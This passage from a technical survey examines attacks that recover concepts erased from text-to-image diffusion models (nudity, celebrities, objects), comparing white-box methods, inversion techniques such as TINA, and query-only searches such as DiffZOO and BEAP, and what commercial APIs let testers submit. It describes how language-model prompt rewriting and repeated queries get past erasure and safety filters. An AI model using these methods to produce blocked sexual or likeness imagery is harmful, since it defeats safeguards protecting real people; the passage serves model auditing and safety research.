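Finding an attack input can require more access to the model than using it. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need the weights to find a prompt, but the finished prompt is text, so using it doesn't require them. RECALL similarly produces an ordinary image, which can be given to any copy of the model that accepts images. CCE needs access to the model's internals both to learn the embedding and to insert it.

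RECALL requires white-box access, and Liu and colleagues recommend it to model owners as a check before release. They list black-box and transfer-based versions as future work. These would let third parties audit a model without its parameters.

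## What an API withholds

A tester outside the company faces two obstacles. Finding an input that makes the model generate the erased concept requires information from inside the model, most usefully gradients, and the tester then needs a way to submit that input. UnlearnDiffAtk faces only the first obstacle because its finished prompt is text, while CCE faces both because it learns a word embedding, which can't be typed into a prompt.

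Testers can sometimes get around the lack of gradients by searching with queries, or by finding the input on a similar model whose internals they can access. But if a service has no field for a type of input, testers can't submit it, no matter how well it works or where they found it.

### What a commercial API returns and accepts

OpenAI's documentation shows how little of a model a commercial service may expose. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Image generation* guide covered two models, gpt-image-2.5-sunburst and gpt-image-2.5-flare. The *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* names newer versions of both and refers readers to the *Image generation* guide for setting up requests. Other providers may offer different options, so a tester has to check each service.

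The table compares the quantities that white-box methods use with what OpenAI offers. The "no" entries are inferred from the output settings in the guide (size, quality, file format, compression and background).

| Quantity | Can the tester read it? | Can the tester supply it? | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Sometimes, in revised form | Yes | P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, RECORD |
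| Picture | Yes, the result and up to three partial images | Yes | RECALL |
| Text embedding | No | No | CCE |
| Starting noise or seed | No | No | Inversion tests |
| Latent at a chosen step | No | No | All of the above |
| Timestep schedule | No | No, only a quality level | All of the above |
| Noise prediction | No | No | All of the above |
| Gradient | No | Not applicable | All of the above except some inversion tests |

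A customer can ask the service to send up to three partial images while it generates a picture, which is the closest the API comes to showing the model's intermediate steps. In a latent diffusion model with a deterministic scheduler, a tester could use two consecutive latents and the schedule to calculate the noise prediction between them. But the service sends partial images as pixels, and the customer can choose only how many to receive, not which steps they come from.

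Some of these quantities may not exist in the service. OpenAI says that its GPT Image models before gpt-image-2 first produce specialised image tokens, and it also charges for the output of the 2.5 models by the image token. A model that builds pictures from tokens may have no starting noise or noise predictions. A tester who doesn't know the architecture can't tell which white-box method would apply.

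OpenAI's *gpt image 2* page lists a dated snapshot, which lets a tester use the same version of the model throughout a long search. The page also marks fine-tuning as unsupported, so the tester can't use OpenAI's own tools to teach that model a new word from example pictures.

### Rewritten prompts and refusals

A service may change a prompt before passing it to the generator. The example response in OpenAI's API reference has a "revised_prompt" field, which suggests that the service sometimes rewrites prompts. In one of OpenAI's two interfaces, the customer's prompt goes to a language model, which calls the image generator as a tool and can decide whether to make a new picture or edit an earlier one. The other interface is better for testing because it lets the customer call the generator directly.

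Rewriting is especially damaging to optimised prompts. The tokens that UnlearnDiffAtk searches for and places in front of a prompt need not form a meaningful phrase, so a program that tidies the wording could delete them. If the service returns the revised prompt, the tester can treat the result as a test of the new wording. Without the revised prompt, the tester can't tell whether a picture with no church means that the erasure held or that the optimised tokens never reached the model.

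Both interfaces also let a customer supply an image and ask the model to change all or part of it, so a tester could submit the kind of picture that RECALL produces. The customer has less control over the edit than someone running Stable Diffusion, who can choose how much noise to add to the picture. For gpt-image-2, OpenAI processes every input image at high fidelity and doesn't let the customer change that setting.

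OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images, and a blocked request returns an error message instead of a picture. The message may include a broad category, such as "sexual" or "violence", and the stage at which the block occurred, either "input" for the request or "output" for the generated picture or a later check. OpenAI deliberately withholds the filter's internal labels and scores.

Error messages for blocked prompts give little help to a search that improves its prompt step by step, because two blocked prompts can return the same message even if one came much closer to the erased concept. Chin and colleagues could switch a safeguard off while their search method, P4D, ran. OpenAI's guide lets customers choose between standard and less restrictive filtering, but it offers no setting that turns filtering off.

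The filter's effect on a test depends on the concept. A filter is unlikely to block a picture of a church, so a tester would normally see whatever the model drew. If the concept is nudity, the filter may hide the pictures that would count as recall, and the tester then has to work out whether the filter or the erasure kept nudity out of the results.

### Inversion tests

The starting noise is the clearest example of an input that an API won't accept. With a deterministic scheduler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture, so a tester can ask whether any starting noise leads an erased model to a picture of the erased concept. The tester can search for such noise by inversion, which means running the scheduler backwards from a picture of the concept.

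Most inversion methods build on DDIM, a widely used deterministic scheduler. In the notation of the noising formula, one DDIM step links two neighbouring latents by

$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

$$a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}}, \qquad b_t = \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t} - a_t\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}$$

Each generation step computes $z_{t-1}$ from $z_t$. Inversion must compute $z_t$ from $z_{t-1}$, but $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation because the denoiser takes $z_t$ as input. Standard DDIM inversion uses the denoiser's prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead. The two latents are similar, so each error is small, but the errors build up over 50 steps.

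In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues used ReNoise, a more accurate inversion method that refines its estimate several times at each step. They used each picture's caption as the prompt. They tested nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn, on up to six concepts each. All the models were derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

They first measured how closely the regenerated picture matched the original, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A higher PSNR means a closer match, and they regard 25 decibels or more as high quality. For every method and concept, they found starting noise that reproduced the erased pictures well. The match was weaker for Van Gogh and churches, where the model has to reproduce brushstrokes and individual bricks.

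The second measure was how likely the recovered noise was under the Gaussian distribution normally used for generation. Rusanovsky and colleagues reasoned that a successful erasure should map pictures of the concept to very unlikely noise without affecting other pictures. They measured how far the noise recovered from pictures of the erased concept was from ordinary Gaussian noise, then divided that distance by the same distance for unrelated photographs. A ratio near 1 means that pictures of the erased concept are about as likely as the unrelated photographs. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes on ESD, and many erased models scored about the same as the original Stable Diffusion.

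Even the published figure of 2.49 may overstate the difference, because it looks like a ratio of squared distances. The average values in the paper's illustration of that score give a ratio of about 1.6, which is about 2.5 when squared.

"Likely" also has a narrow meaning here. For a noise vector $z_T$ with $D$ = 16,384 numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z_T) = \frac{D}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert_2^2$$

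so the measure depends only on the vector's length. In one model with nudity erased, the average was about 24,400 for the nude pictures, 24,900 for the unrelated photographs and 23,300 for random noise, with a standard deviation of only 91 for the random noise. The recovered noise was as ordinary as that of any other photograph. But these averages correspond to vectors about 7% and 10% longer than typical random noise, and a service that draws fresh noise for each request would practically never start from one that long.

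Rusanovsky and colleagues also found that the same picture can come from many different starting noises. For five pictures of each concept, they began the search from at least ten unrelated photographs and recovered a different starting noise each time. A developer who made one of these noises harmless would leave the others in place.

#### Inversion without a prompt

Using the caption gives the erasure a chance to interfere, because most erasure methods change how the model responds to text. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, therefore used an empty prompt throughout. Standard inversion is less accurate without a caption, so TINA corrects each latent by gradient descent on

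$$L_{\mathrm{TINA}} = \left\lVert a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - z_t \right\rVert_2^2$$

The loss is zero when $z_t$ satisfies the DDIM equation exactly. TINA makes 25 updates at each of 50 steps, or 1,250 per picture, and each update requires a gradient through the denoiser. The same erased model then generates a picture from the recovered noise, again with an empty prompt. On an ESD model with the tench (a freshwater fish) erased, TINA had an attack success rate of 70%, compared with 30% for standard inversion with a caption and 46% for TINA with too few updates.

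TINA did especially well against erasure methods that resist optimised prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for nudity, with results from the later version, TINA+. SalUn changes the weights that matter most to the erased concept, and STEREO uses adversarial training.

| Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.05% | 82.39% | 86.44% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.24% | 78.87% | 92.37% |
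| SalUn | 13.38% | 71.13% | 73.73% |
| STEREO | 25.35% | 80.99% | 97.46% |

Xiang and colleagues concluded that TINA's success "proves" that erasure only hides visual knowledge. Five months later, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) undercut that argument by applying inversion to a denoiser with random weights, which had never learned anything. Standard inversion and TINA both reproduced pictures of Taylor Swift closely enough to recognise her, so a successful reconstruction doesn't by itself show that the model knows the concept.

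The latents from the random network had an unusual feature that made the problem detectable. In normal diffusion, the expected squared length of a latent at step $t$ is

$$m_t = \bar{\alpha}_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2 + (1-\bar{\alpha}_t)D$$

which grows towards $D$ as noise replaces the picture. In the random network, the latents became much too short. TINA+ adds a penalty when a latent's squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below $m_t$. It also skips the first tenth of the inversion, where the calculation is least stable, by adding random noise to the picture directly. With both changes, the identity detector no longer recognised Taylor Swift in any of the three reconstructions that the paper shows from the random network.

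Success rates on erased models stayed high after this correction. For three celebrities erased with STEREO, all five prompt-based attacks scored 0%, while TINA+ scored 94%, 46% and 64%. The nudity rates rose, but the percentages imply 142 test cases for TINA and 118 for TINA+, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. On ESD, the rate fell from 70% to 60% for Van Gogh and from 70% to 64% for the tench.

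A random network is still an easy control to pass, because it has learned nothing about pictures. A harder control would be a model trained on ordinary pictures that included no churches. Such a model might still reproduce a given church from what it had learned about walls, windows and sky. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, TINA+ recovered churches at rates between 78% and 94% across eight erasure methods, while UnlearnDiffAtk's rates ranged from 4% to 98%. The narrow range for TINA+ could mean that all eight methods leave nearly the same visual knowledge behind. It could also mean that TINA+ partly measures how well a trained model reproduces any picture it receives.

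Rusanovsky and colleagues have some evidence that inversion can't reproduce every image. When they cut a picture of a church into small patches and shuffled them, the model reproduced the result poorly, at 15 decibels. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a shuffled picture is far stranger than a photograph of an unfamiliar building.

#### Why the result stays in the laboratory

An API blocks both stages of inversion, which are finding the starting noise and generating an image from it. To find the noise, the tester needs a noise prediction at every step, and TINA and TINA+ also need gradients. Rusanovsky and colleagues list the need for white-box access as a limitation of their analysis. Even if someone with the weights supplied the noise, an ordinary API customer would have no way to submit its 16,384 numbers.

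A seed field wouldn't help much. A seed is a number from which the program generates the starting noise, so it selects one array from a fixed list. A 32-bit seed gives about 4.3 billion choices, but the noise has 16,384 dimensions, so the best match to a given target would have a correlation of only about 0.05 with it.

Uploading a picture doesn't give the tester control of the starting latent either, at least in Stable Diffusion, because the program adds its own random noise before denoising begins. Developers can use inversion to find out what an erased model can still draw, and this matters for models with public weights, whose users can choose any starting noise. But inversion doesn't show what a customer could do through a text or image field.

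### Concept arithmetic and the "black-box" label

Starting noise is clearly an internal quantity, but some methods labelled "black-box" also need inputs that an API doesn't accept. *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (Petsiuk and Saenko, 2024) describes one such method, concept arithmetic, which combines the model's responses to several concepts during generation, without gradients or optimisation.

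Ordinary guidance steers the latent in one direction, the difference that the prompt makes to the noise prediction. Compositional generation adds several such directions together:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \sum_j w_j\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_j) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\,]$$

Here $c_j$ is the embedding of concept $j$, and $w_j$ is its weight, which may be negative. Petsiuk and Saenko choose concepts whose directions add up to the erased concept's direction, or to a sum that contains it. An erasure that blocks the concept's name may not block this combination.

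The method takes little compute for anyone who runs the model. Each added concept requires one more pass through the U-Net per denoising step, so with 50 steps and guidance, one extra concept raises the total from 100 passes to 150. But the tester has to add the predictions together before the scheduler takes its next step, which isn't possible through an API that accepts only text. Putting all the concepts into one prompt produces a single embedding and a single prediction, which generally differs from the weighted sum.

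In *Whispers in the Noise*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe concept arithmetic as a notable attempt at recovering concepts under black-box constraints, although they note that it combines noise predictions. They argue instead that a model's concepts overlap too much for the arithmetic to recover a chosen concept reliably. They also label their own method, ConceptAgent, as black-box, although it starts denoising from a noisy latent that the tester prepares.

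These methods are black-box in that they don't need to read the weights or compute gradients, but they do need control over the generation process. A tester has that control when running the model, but usually not when calling an API. Some services offer a small part of it through a negative prompt, a second text field for things the picture should not contain. In Stable Diffusion, the prediction for the negative prompt replaces the one for the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so the customer can subtract one concept from another. Concept arithmetic requires much more control, because it combines an arbitrary number of predictions and gives each its own weight, which the customer can't do.

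## Searching by queries alone

A tester who can only send prompts can still run a detector on each returned picture and use its score as the loss, even if the provider reveals nothing about the model. The tester lacks only the gradient, which DiffZOO estimates from differences between scores. BEAP uses no gradients and instead has a language model propose new prompts.

### Estimating a gradient from pictures

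Zeroth-order optimisation estimates a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the loss changes. The central-difference formula does this for one number at a time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+\mu e_i)-L(x-\mu e_i)}{2\mu}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $e_i$ is an array with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu$ is a small step. Each number in $x$ takes two queries, one on either side of its current value.

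In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text embedding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, so estimating the gradient by central differences takes 118,272 queries, two for each number. A tester with the weights gets all 59,136 derivatives from one backward pass. UnlearnDiffAtk's published settings for nudity use 40 iterations of gradient updates. Replacing just 40 gradients with central differences would take about 4.7 million pictures for a single prompt. A one-sided difference, which compares every change with the same unchanged input, is less accurate but needs only 59,137 queries per estimate.

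This calculation shows how useful a gradient is, but the method isn't practical because an ordinary API doesn't accept embeddings. If a service accepts images, a full central-difference estimate of the gradient would take almost 1.6 million queries for a 512×512 colour image, which has 786,432 values.

A random-direction estimator changes all the numbers at once. It draws an array $u$ of standard Gaussian numbers and computes

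$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x+\mu u)-L(x-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

This takes two queries however large the input is. The fraction measures the slope of the loss along $u$, and multiplying by $u$ turns that slope into a guess at the whole gradient. For very small $\mu$, the guesses average out to the true gradient $g$, but each one is very inaccurate. If the tester averages the guesses from $n$ directions over an input of $d$ numbers, the expected squared error is

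$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{g}-g\rVert_2^2 = \frac{d+1}{n}\,\lVert g\rVert_2^2$$

With one direction and 59,136 numbers, the typical error is about 243 times as long as the gradient. Even reducing the error to the length of the gradient takes 59,137 directions, or 118,274 queries. That is two more queries than the coordinate-by-coordinate method needs, and that method would give a much better estimate.

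An optimiser doesn't need an accurate gradient at every step, because the errors can partly cancel over many small steps. The total number of queries still grows with the size of the input. *Gradientless Descent* (2019) describes growth that is at least linear in the dimension as a general feature of zeroth-order optimisation. *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025) reports that the number of queries grows linearly even when a random-direction estimator has the lowest variance it can reach.

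Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have underexplored zeroth-order methods and wrongly dismiss them as underpowered. They say the methods have already worked well on relatively low-dimensional inputs, in which they include images and token sequences. Those inputs are low-dimensional compared with the billions of weights in a large model. But the successes they mention include attacks on image classifiers, which only have to return a classification for each query, while a text-to-image service has to generate a whole picture.

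Their remedy for high dimensions is to search a smaller space. If the random changes stay within a subspace of $r$ dimensions, the variance grows with $r$ instead of $d$, but the estimate recovers only the part of the gradient in that subspace. A randomly chosen subspace of 100 dimensions would contain, on average, 0.17% of the squared length of a gradient with 59,136 numbers, so the tester has to know something about where the useful changes lie. Sparse gradients can also reduce the number of queries needed. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) discusses methods whose query counts depend mainly on how many numbers affect the loss, and only logarithmically on the total. There is no obvious reason to expect such sparsity in a text embedding, since all 77 positions feed the cross-attention layers.

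If a service draws new starting noise for each request, the loss varies even when the input stays the same. When this variation has standard deviation $\sigma$, it adds an error of about $\sigma/(\sqrt{2}\,\mu)$ to a central difference with step size $\mu$. Reducing $\mu$ would make the central difference more accurate for a smooth, noiseless function, but here it also increases the error from the noise.

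### Choosing among synonyms

*DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) narrows the search by starting from an ordinary prompt and only replacing its tokens with synonyms. The language model BERT supplies 20 candidates for each position. The method needs no text encoder, so it works with a service that accepts only text.

The choice of synonyms is discrete, so DiffZOO optimises probabilities. Each position $i$ has a probability $z_i$ that its token is replaced and 20 weights $u_{i,j}$ that set the chance of choosing each synonym if it is. The program draws a prompt at random from these probabilities, sends it to the generator and scores the picture. A ten-token prompt has 10 replacement probabilities and 200 synonym weights, so the program optimises 210 numbers instead of 59,136.

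Each search begins by drawing eight prompts and testing them. If one recovers the concept, the search stops. Otherwise, DiffZOO estimates a gradient for the probabilities, updates them and draws eight more prompts, for up to five rounds of updates. It estimates the derivative for each replacement probability as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{12}\frac{L(z_i+\delta_k)-L(z_i-\delta_k)}{2\delta_k}, \qquad \delta_k = 10^{-5}\,\xi_k,\quad \xi_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

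and uses the same formula for the synonym weights. It then averages 16 such estimates before each update.

Dang and colleagues don't state how many queries a search takes, and their formula can be read in two ways. If the program changes one number at a time, a ten-token prompt needs 210 × 2 × 12 × 16 = 80,640 queries per update, or 403,200 over five updates. If it changes all the numbers together and reuses each pair of pictures, five updates take only 1,920 queries. Testing the prompts adds at most 48 queries to either total.

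The running times suggest that the smaller figure is correct. Dang and colleagues tested DiffZOO-Lite, which chooses synonyms at random and tests as many candidate prompts as DiffZOO but makes no gradient estimates. On nudity, DiffZOO took an average of 40.3 hours, about 18 times as long as DiffZOO-Lite's 2.2 hours. Changing one number at a time would have required thousands of times as many pictures as DiffZOO-Lite. A full search therefore probably takes nearly 2,000 queries, and a search that succeeds early takes far fewer.

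#### Can such small changes carry a signal?

DiffZOO changes the probabilities by about 0.00001, but the generator receives only a prompt drawn from them. Whether such a tiny change affects the picture depends on how the program draws the two prompts in each pair.

If the search uses the same random numbers for both prompts in a pair, a token's keep-or-replace decision differs only when its random number falls between $z_i-\delta_k$ and $z_i+\delta_k$, a gap about 0.000016 wide on average. For a ten-token prompt, this happens in about one pair in 6,300, but a full search has only 12 × 16 × 5 = 960 pairs. The choice of synonyms adds a similarly small chance of a difference. In most searches, the two prompts would therefore be identical in every pair. With the same starting noise, they would produce identical pictures and an estimated gradient of exactly zero.

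If the program instead draws each prompt with fresh random numbers, the pictures usually differ, almost entirely because of the new draw. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, changing a probability by 0.00001 in each direction changes the expected loss by at most 0.00002. If half the prompts succeed, the difference between two random results has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The program would have to average more than a billion pairs to reduce the random error to the size of the change in expected loss.

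A large change would work much better than a tiny perturbation. DiffZOO decides separately whether to replace each token, so the expected loss is linear in each $z_i$. Its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is therefore the average loss with token $i$ replaced minus the average loss with it kept. A tester could estimate this difference by comparing pictures generated with and without the replacement. The comparison would still need many pictures, because the other tokens also vary, but the effect would be large enough to see.

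*Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) studies this class of problem, in which the variable being optimised also changes the distribution of the random outcomes. One bound it surveys grows as $d^4\varepsilon^{-6}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target size of the remaining gradient. Such bounds are worst cases and leave out constants, so they can't be used to predict DiffZOO's query count, but they suggest that five updates would be very few.

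#### DiffZOO's results

The experiments give some support to the gradient estimates despite this problem. Dang and colleagues tested ESD, two other erasure methods (Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not), and three settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, using 100 I2P prompts for nudity and 100 for violence. The table gives the ASR for ESD and the average over all six, recalculated from the individual rates.

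| Method | Nudity, ESD | Nudity, average | Violence, ESD | Violence, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 9% | 21.33% | 11% | 5.67% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 36% | 48.67% | 27% | 23.17% |
| DiffZOO-Lite | 39% | 49.83% | 62% | 80.17% |
| DiffZOO | 52% | 58.33% | 85% | 93.33% |

According to its abstract, DiffZOO has an average success rate 8.5% higher than that of previous work. That matches the gap in percentage points between DiffZOO and DiffZOO-Lite on nudity. The gap to Ring-A-Bell, which uses CLIP's text encoder, is 9.66 points when calculated from the individual rates. It looks larger in the published table, which lists Ring-A-Bell's average as 42.67%, although its six rates average 48.67%.

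Most of the improvement over the original prompts comes from random synonyms. DiffZOO-Lite raised the nudity rate on ESD from 9% to 39% without using a gradient. Testing up to 48 prompts gives the attack many chances to succeed, and changing the words moves the prompt away from the embeddings ESD trained against.

DiffZOO still beat DiffZOO-Lite on all six models for both concepts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The released code may estimate the gradient differently from the published formula, or some other part of the update may help. DiffZOO also generated far more pictures than DiffZOO-Lite. A fairer control would test random substitution with as many prompts as DiffZOO uses in total, including those used to estimate gradients.

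The advantage didn't hold for the models that Dang and colleagues call online services. DiffZOO-Lite did better in three of four comparisons, including 70% to 55% for nudity on the Stability AI model and 95% to 70% for violence. Each rate is based on only 20 prompts, but the results don't suggest that gradient estimation helps in general.

Dang and colleagues used open-source versions as stand-ins for Stability AI's service and DALL·E 2, because network delays, query limits and refusals made quantitative testing of the live services impractical. In a separate experiment, they added Stable Diffusion's image filter to three of the protected models. DiffZOO's success rate for nudity fell from 52% to 38% on ESD and from 87% to 65% on Forget-Me-Not.

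### Letting a language model rewrite the prompt

DiffZOO changes a prompt one token at a time, and the results often read badly. A language model can rewrite the whole description and keep it fluent. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-box Embedding-Aware Prompting (BEAP), which uses a language model to search for prompts by trial and error.

BEAP starts with the name of the erased concept and an ordinary prompt. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1 in the main experiments, writes ten candidate prompts. The erased model draws a picture from each, and BEAP gives each picture three scores:

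- A concept detector checks for the erased concept. BEAP uses NudeNet for nudity and DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, for objects.
- ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, measures how well the picture matches the original prompt.
- An aesthetic predictor scores its visual quality.

BEAP then selects three of the ten candidates. If candidate $i$ has an ImageReward score of $R_i$, its chance of selection in a single draw is

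$$p_i = \frac{\exp(R_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}\exp(R_j/\tau)}$$

Raising the temperature $\tau$ gives lower-scoring candidates a better chance of being selected. The language model receives the selected prompts with their three scores and generates ten new candidates. The search ends when one picture passes all three thresholds or after ten rounds, so it uses at most 100 queries. If no picture passes, BEAP keeps the best candidate, giving priority to the presence of the concept.

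The language model can use separate scores to identify what went wrong. One candidate may recover the concept but lose the original scene, while another keeps the scene without the concept, and the two could have the same total score. Requiring all three scores to pass also makes it harder for the search to exploit a weakness in one of them, for example with a distorted picture that triggers the detector.

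#### Related words from a separate encoder

BEAP also gives the language model 20 words related to the erased concept. To find them, it takes $N$ pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether they mention the concept, such as "a photo of a church" and "a photo of a building". A text encoder $f$ turns each sentence into an array, and BEAP averages the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{\text{with}})-f(P_i^{\text{without}})\big]$$

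It compares $v$ with the embedding of each word in a fixed vocabulary, such as the Oxford 3000, and keeps the words whose embeddings are closest to $v$ in direction. Using several pairs of sentences captures more of the concept than embedding its name alone.

BEAP doesn't need the tested model's own encoder to find related words, since the words are only suggestions for ordinary text. In the main experiments, though, Komaei Koma and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their experiment with a different encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, is a fairer test of whether BEAP works without the model's own encoder. Over four erasure methods, the success rate averaged 98% with OpenCLIP, 97.5% with the matching CLIP encoder and 94.25% without the related words.

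The word list therefore helps a little, and the choice of encoder hardly matters. The final prompts contained only one or two of the listed words on average. The list helped most on MACE, where the rate rose from 86% to 97%. On ESD, the matching encoder's list lowered the rate from 99% to 95%.

Some of the other results are hard to explain. A list of ten words produced a 72% success rate on ESD, compared with 99% without a list. Increasing the number of candidates per round from 10 to 15 lowered one rate on UCE from 95% to 77%, even though the search could test more prompts. Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest that a short list may narrow the range of prompts the language model proposes, and that a large batch may contain more repetition. The rates may also vary considerably between runs, in which case small differences between versions of BEAP mean little.

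#### What BEAP recovered

For the main test, Komaei Koma and colleagues used the 200 I2P prompts with the highest nudity percentages. They tested UCE, ESD, MACE and two methods that add small modules to the network, SPM and Receler. In the October version, they classified the final pictures with OpenNSFW2. The search didn't use this detector, so BEAP couldn't have tuned its prompts to it. The average attack success rate was 97.8% for BEAP and 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which had white-box access.

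The May version used NudeNet both during the search and for the final score. The table gives its results. The last column shows the stricter combined score, which requires a picture to pass all three thresholds.

| Erasure method | Prompt alone | Ring-A-Bell | BEAP without related words | BEAP | BEAP, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6% | 32% | 95% | 99% | 28% |
| ESD | 46% | 55% | 99% | 95% | 69% |
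| MACE | 12% | 2% | 86% | 97% | 42% |
| SPM | 46% | 60% | 96% | 99% | 72% |
| Receler | 26% | 61% | 97% | 99% | 55% |
| Average | 27.2% | 42.0% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 53.2% |

BEAP's average was also 97.8% in the May version, which used a different detector, NudeNet. Two detectors can agree closely on explicit pictures, but an exact match over five models and 200 prompts is surprising. Comparing the individual rates in the two versions would help show whether the October figure is independent confirmation.

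Just over half of BEAP's searches produced a picture that also matched the original prompt and met the quality threshold. UCE did worst on this combined score, and Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute that mainly to the poor pictures it makes even without an attack. The combined score isn't independent of the search, which ImageReward and the aesthetic score help guide.

The unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced detectable nudity from only 50% of the original prompts, and 17% passed the combined test. BEAP's rate of 97.8% must therefore include many prompts that didn't produce nudity before erasure. In those cases, the rewritten prompt may have succeeded partly because it described nudity more clearly than the original. Komaei Koma and colleagues could have separated this effect from recall by running the original prompts through the same search on the unerased model.

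The evidence is clearer for an object, the golf ball. With 50 prompts that named a golf ball, the unerased model drew one 98% of the time, while the model erased with Receler never did. In the May version, BEAP raised Receler's rate to 92%, and Ring-A-Bell raised it to 8%. DINOv2 both guided this search and judged the result. The October version added a separate ResNet-50 classifier to make the final judgment. UCE had barely erased the golf ball, since 88% of the unmodified prompts still produced one.

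BEAP's prompts also read more naturally than those from Ring-A-Bell. A gibberish detector flagged 26% of them, compared with 51% of the original I2P prompts and all of Ring-A-Bell's. Fluent prompts should therefore survive a service's rewriting better. This doesn't establish the abstract's broader claim that safety filters can't detect the prompts, because a content filter checks what a prompt requests, and the gibberish detector only checks whether it looks like language.

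### Why BEAP outscored a white-box attack

BEAP's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk is a comparison of two search strategies, and it is weak evidence about how much access to the weights helps. Someone with the weights can do everything an API customer can, including run BEAP.

BEAP can change the prompt much more than UnlearnDiffAtk, whose published settings for nudity add only five tokens to the original. If the original wording triggers the erasure, those five tokens must overcome its effect. BEAP can replace the whole description and refer to the concept indirectly, and indirect prompts are a known weakness of erased models. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that tests five erasure methods on objects, celebrities, art styles, sexual content and copyrighted material, found that the methods struggle when a prompt refers to the erased concept without naming it.

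The combined score suggests how much BEAP uses this freedom, since many of its pictures contained nudity but failed the tests of quality or agreement with the original prompt. Producing the concept while preserving the original scene is harder than producing the concept alone, so a fair comparison would require the same degree of agreement with the prompt from both methods.

BEAP also gets its feedback from finished images, while UnlearnDiffAtk computes its loss on single denoising steps. BEAP's feedback contains much less information per query, but it measures the final image.

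Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. If each new prompt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 99.4% of the time. BEAP's attempts aren't independent, but a high success rate could still come from the number of attempts, so it doesn't prove that the feedback works. The paper's ablations vary the related words, the encoder and the number of candidates. It would be useful to also test a version that writes 100 candidates without seeing any scores, just as DiffZOO-Lite removes the gradient estimates from DiffZOO.

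UnlearnDiffAtk might also have scored higher than 56.2% with more iterations, more added tokens or several random starts. Its published settings stop after 40 iterations, whereas P4D's searches ran for 3,000 updates. Komaei Koma and colleagues list their settings for Ring-A-Bell, including a population of 200 and 3,000 generations, but give none for UnlearnDiffAtk, so readers can't tell whether they used its default settings or tuned the search for these models.

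The earlier figures for UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD with nudity erased ranged from 51.41% to 80%, but *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports only 3.70%. Its test was harder even without erasure, since UnlearnDiffAtk scored just 39.51% on the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4. But CCE, which also uses the weights, scored 53.41% on ESD there. On MACE, CCE scored 61.82% and UnlearnDiffAtk 2.47%. A low score for UnlearnDiffAtk therefore doesn't rule out a higher score for another white-box attack.

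BEAP's result still matters for API testing, because 100 queries and a fluent rewrite can evidently recover concepts that the original prompts don't. But its experiments were much easier than testing a commercial service. The models in the main comparison were all copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with concepts erased, and they ran without safety filters or rate limits. Komaei Koma and colleagues also used the random seed and guidance scale that I2P supplies for each prompt. With a fixed seed, any change in the picture comes from the new wording, and a successful prompt gives the same picture again. A service that draws new noise for every request would give the language model less reliable feedback, and a prompt that succeeded once might fail the next time.

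## Carrying text prompts over from a substitute model

DiffZOO and BEAP send every candidate prompt to the model under test, which uses up queries and exposes the search to refusals and random noise. A tester can instead search on a substitute model whose internals are accessible and send only the finished prompt to the API. This works only if the prompt transfers, meaning an input found on one model also works on another. REFORGE, which searches for pictures, also relies on transfer.

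### What the two models need to share

Transfer can fail at the text encoder or at the denoiser. If the tested model has a different encoder, a prompt that gave a useful embedding on the substitute may give an unrelated one. If the encoder is the same, the tested model's denoiser may still not generate the concept from that embedding.

A picture may lack the concept because the denoiser no longer generates it or because the encoders don't match. Only the first is evidence that the erasure works, at least for that prompt. A tester who sees only the picture can't tell which happened.

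Most published experiments avoid the mismatch. ESD and UCE edit the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and leave its text encoder unchanged, and anyone can download the original model. The tester therefore has the exact text encoder and a denoiser similar to the erased one, but may have neither when testing a closed commercial model.

### Ring-A-Bell

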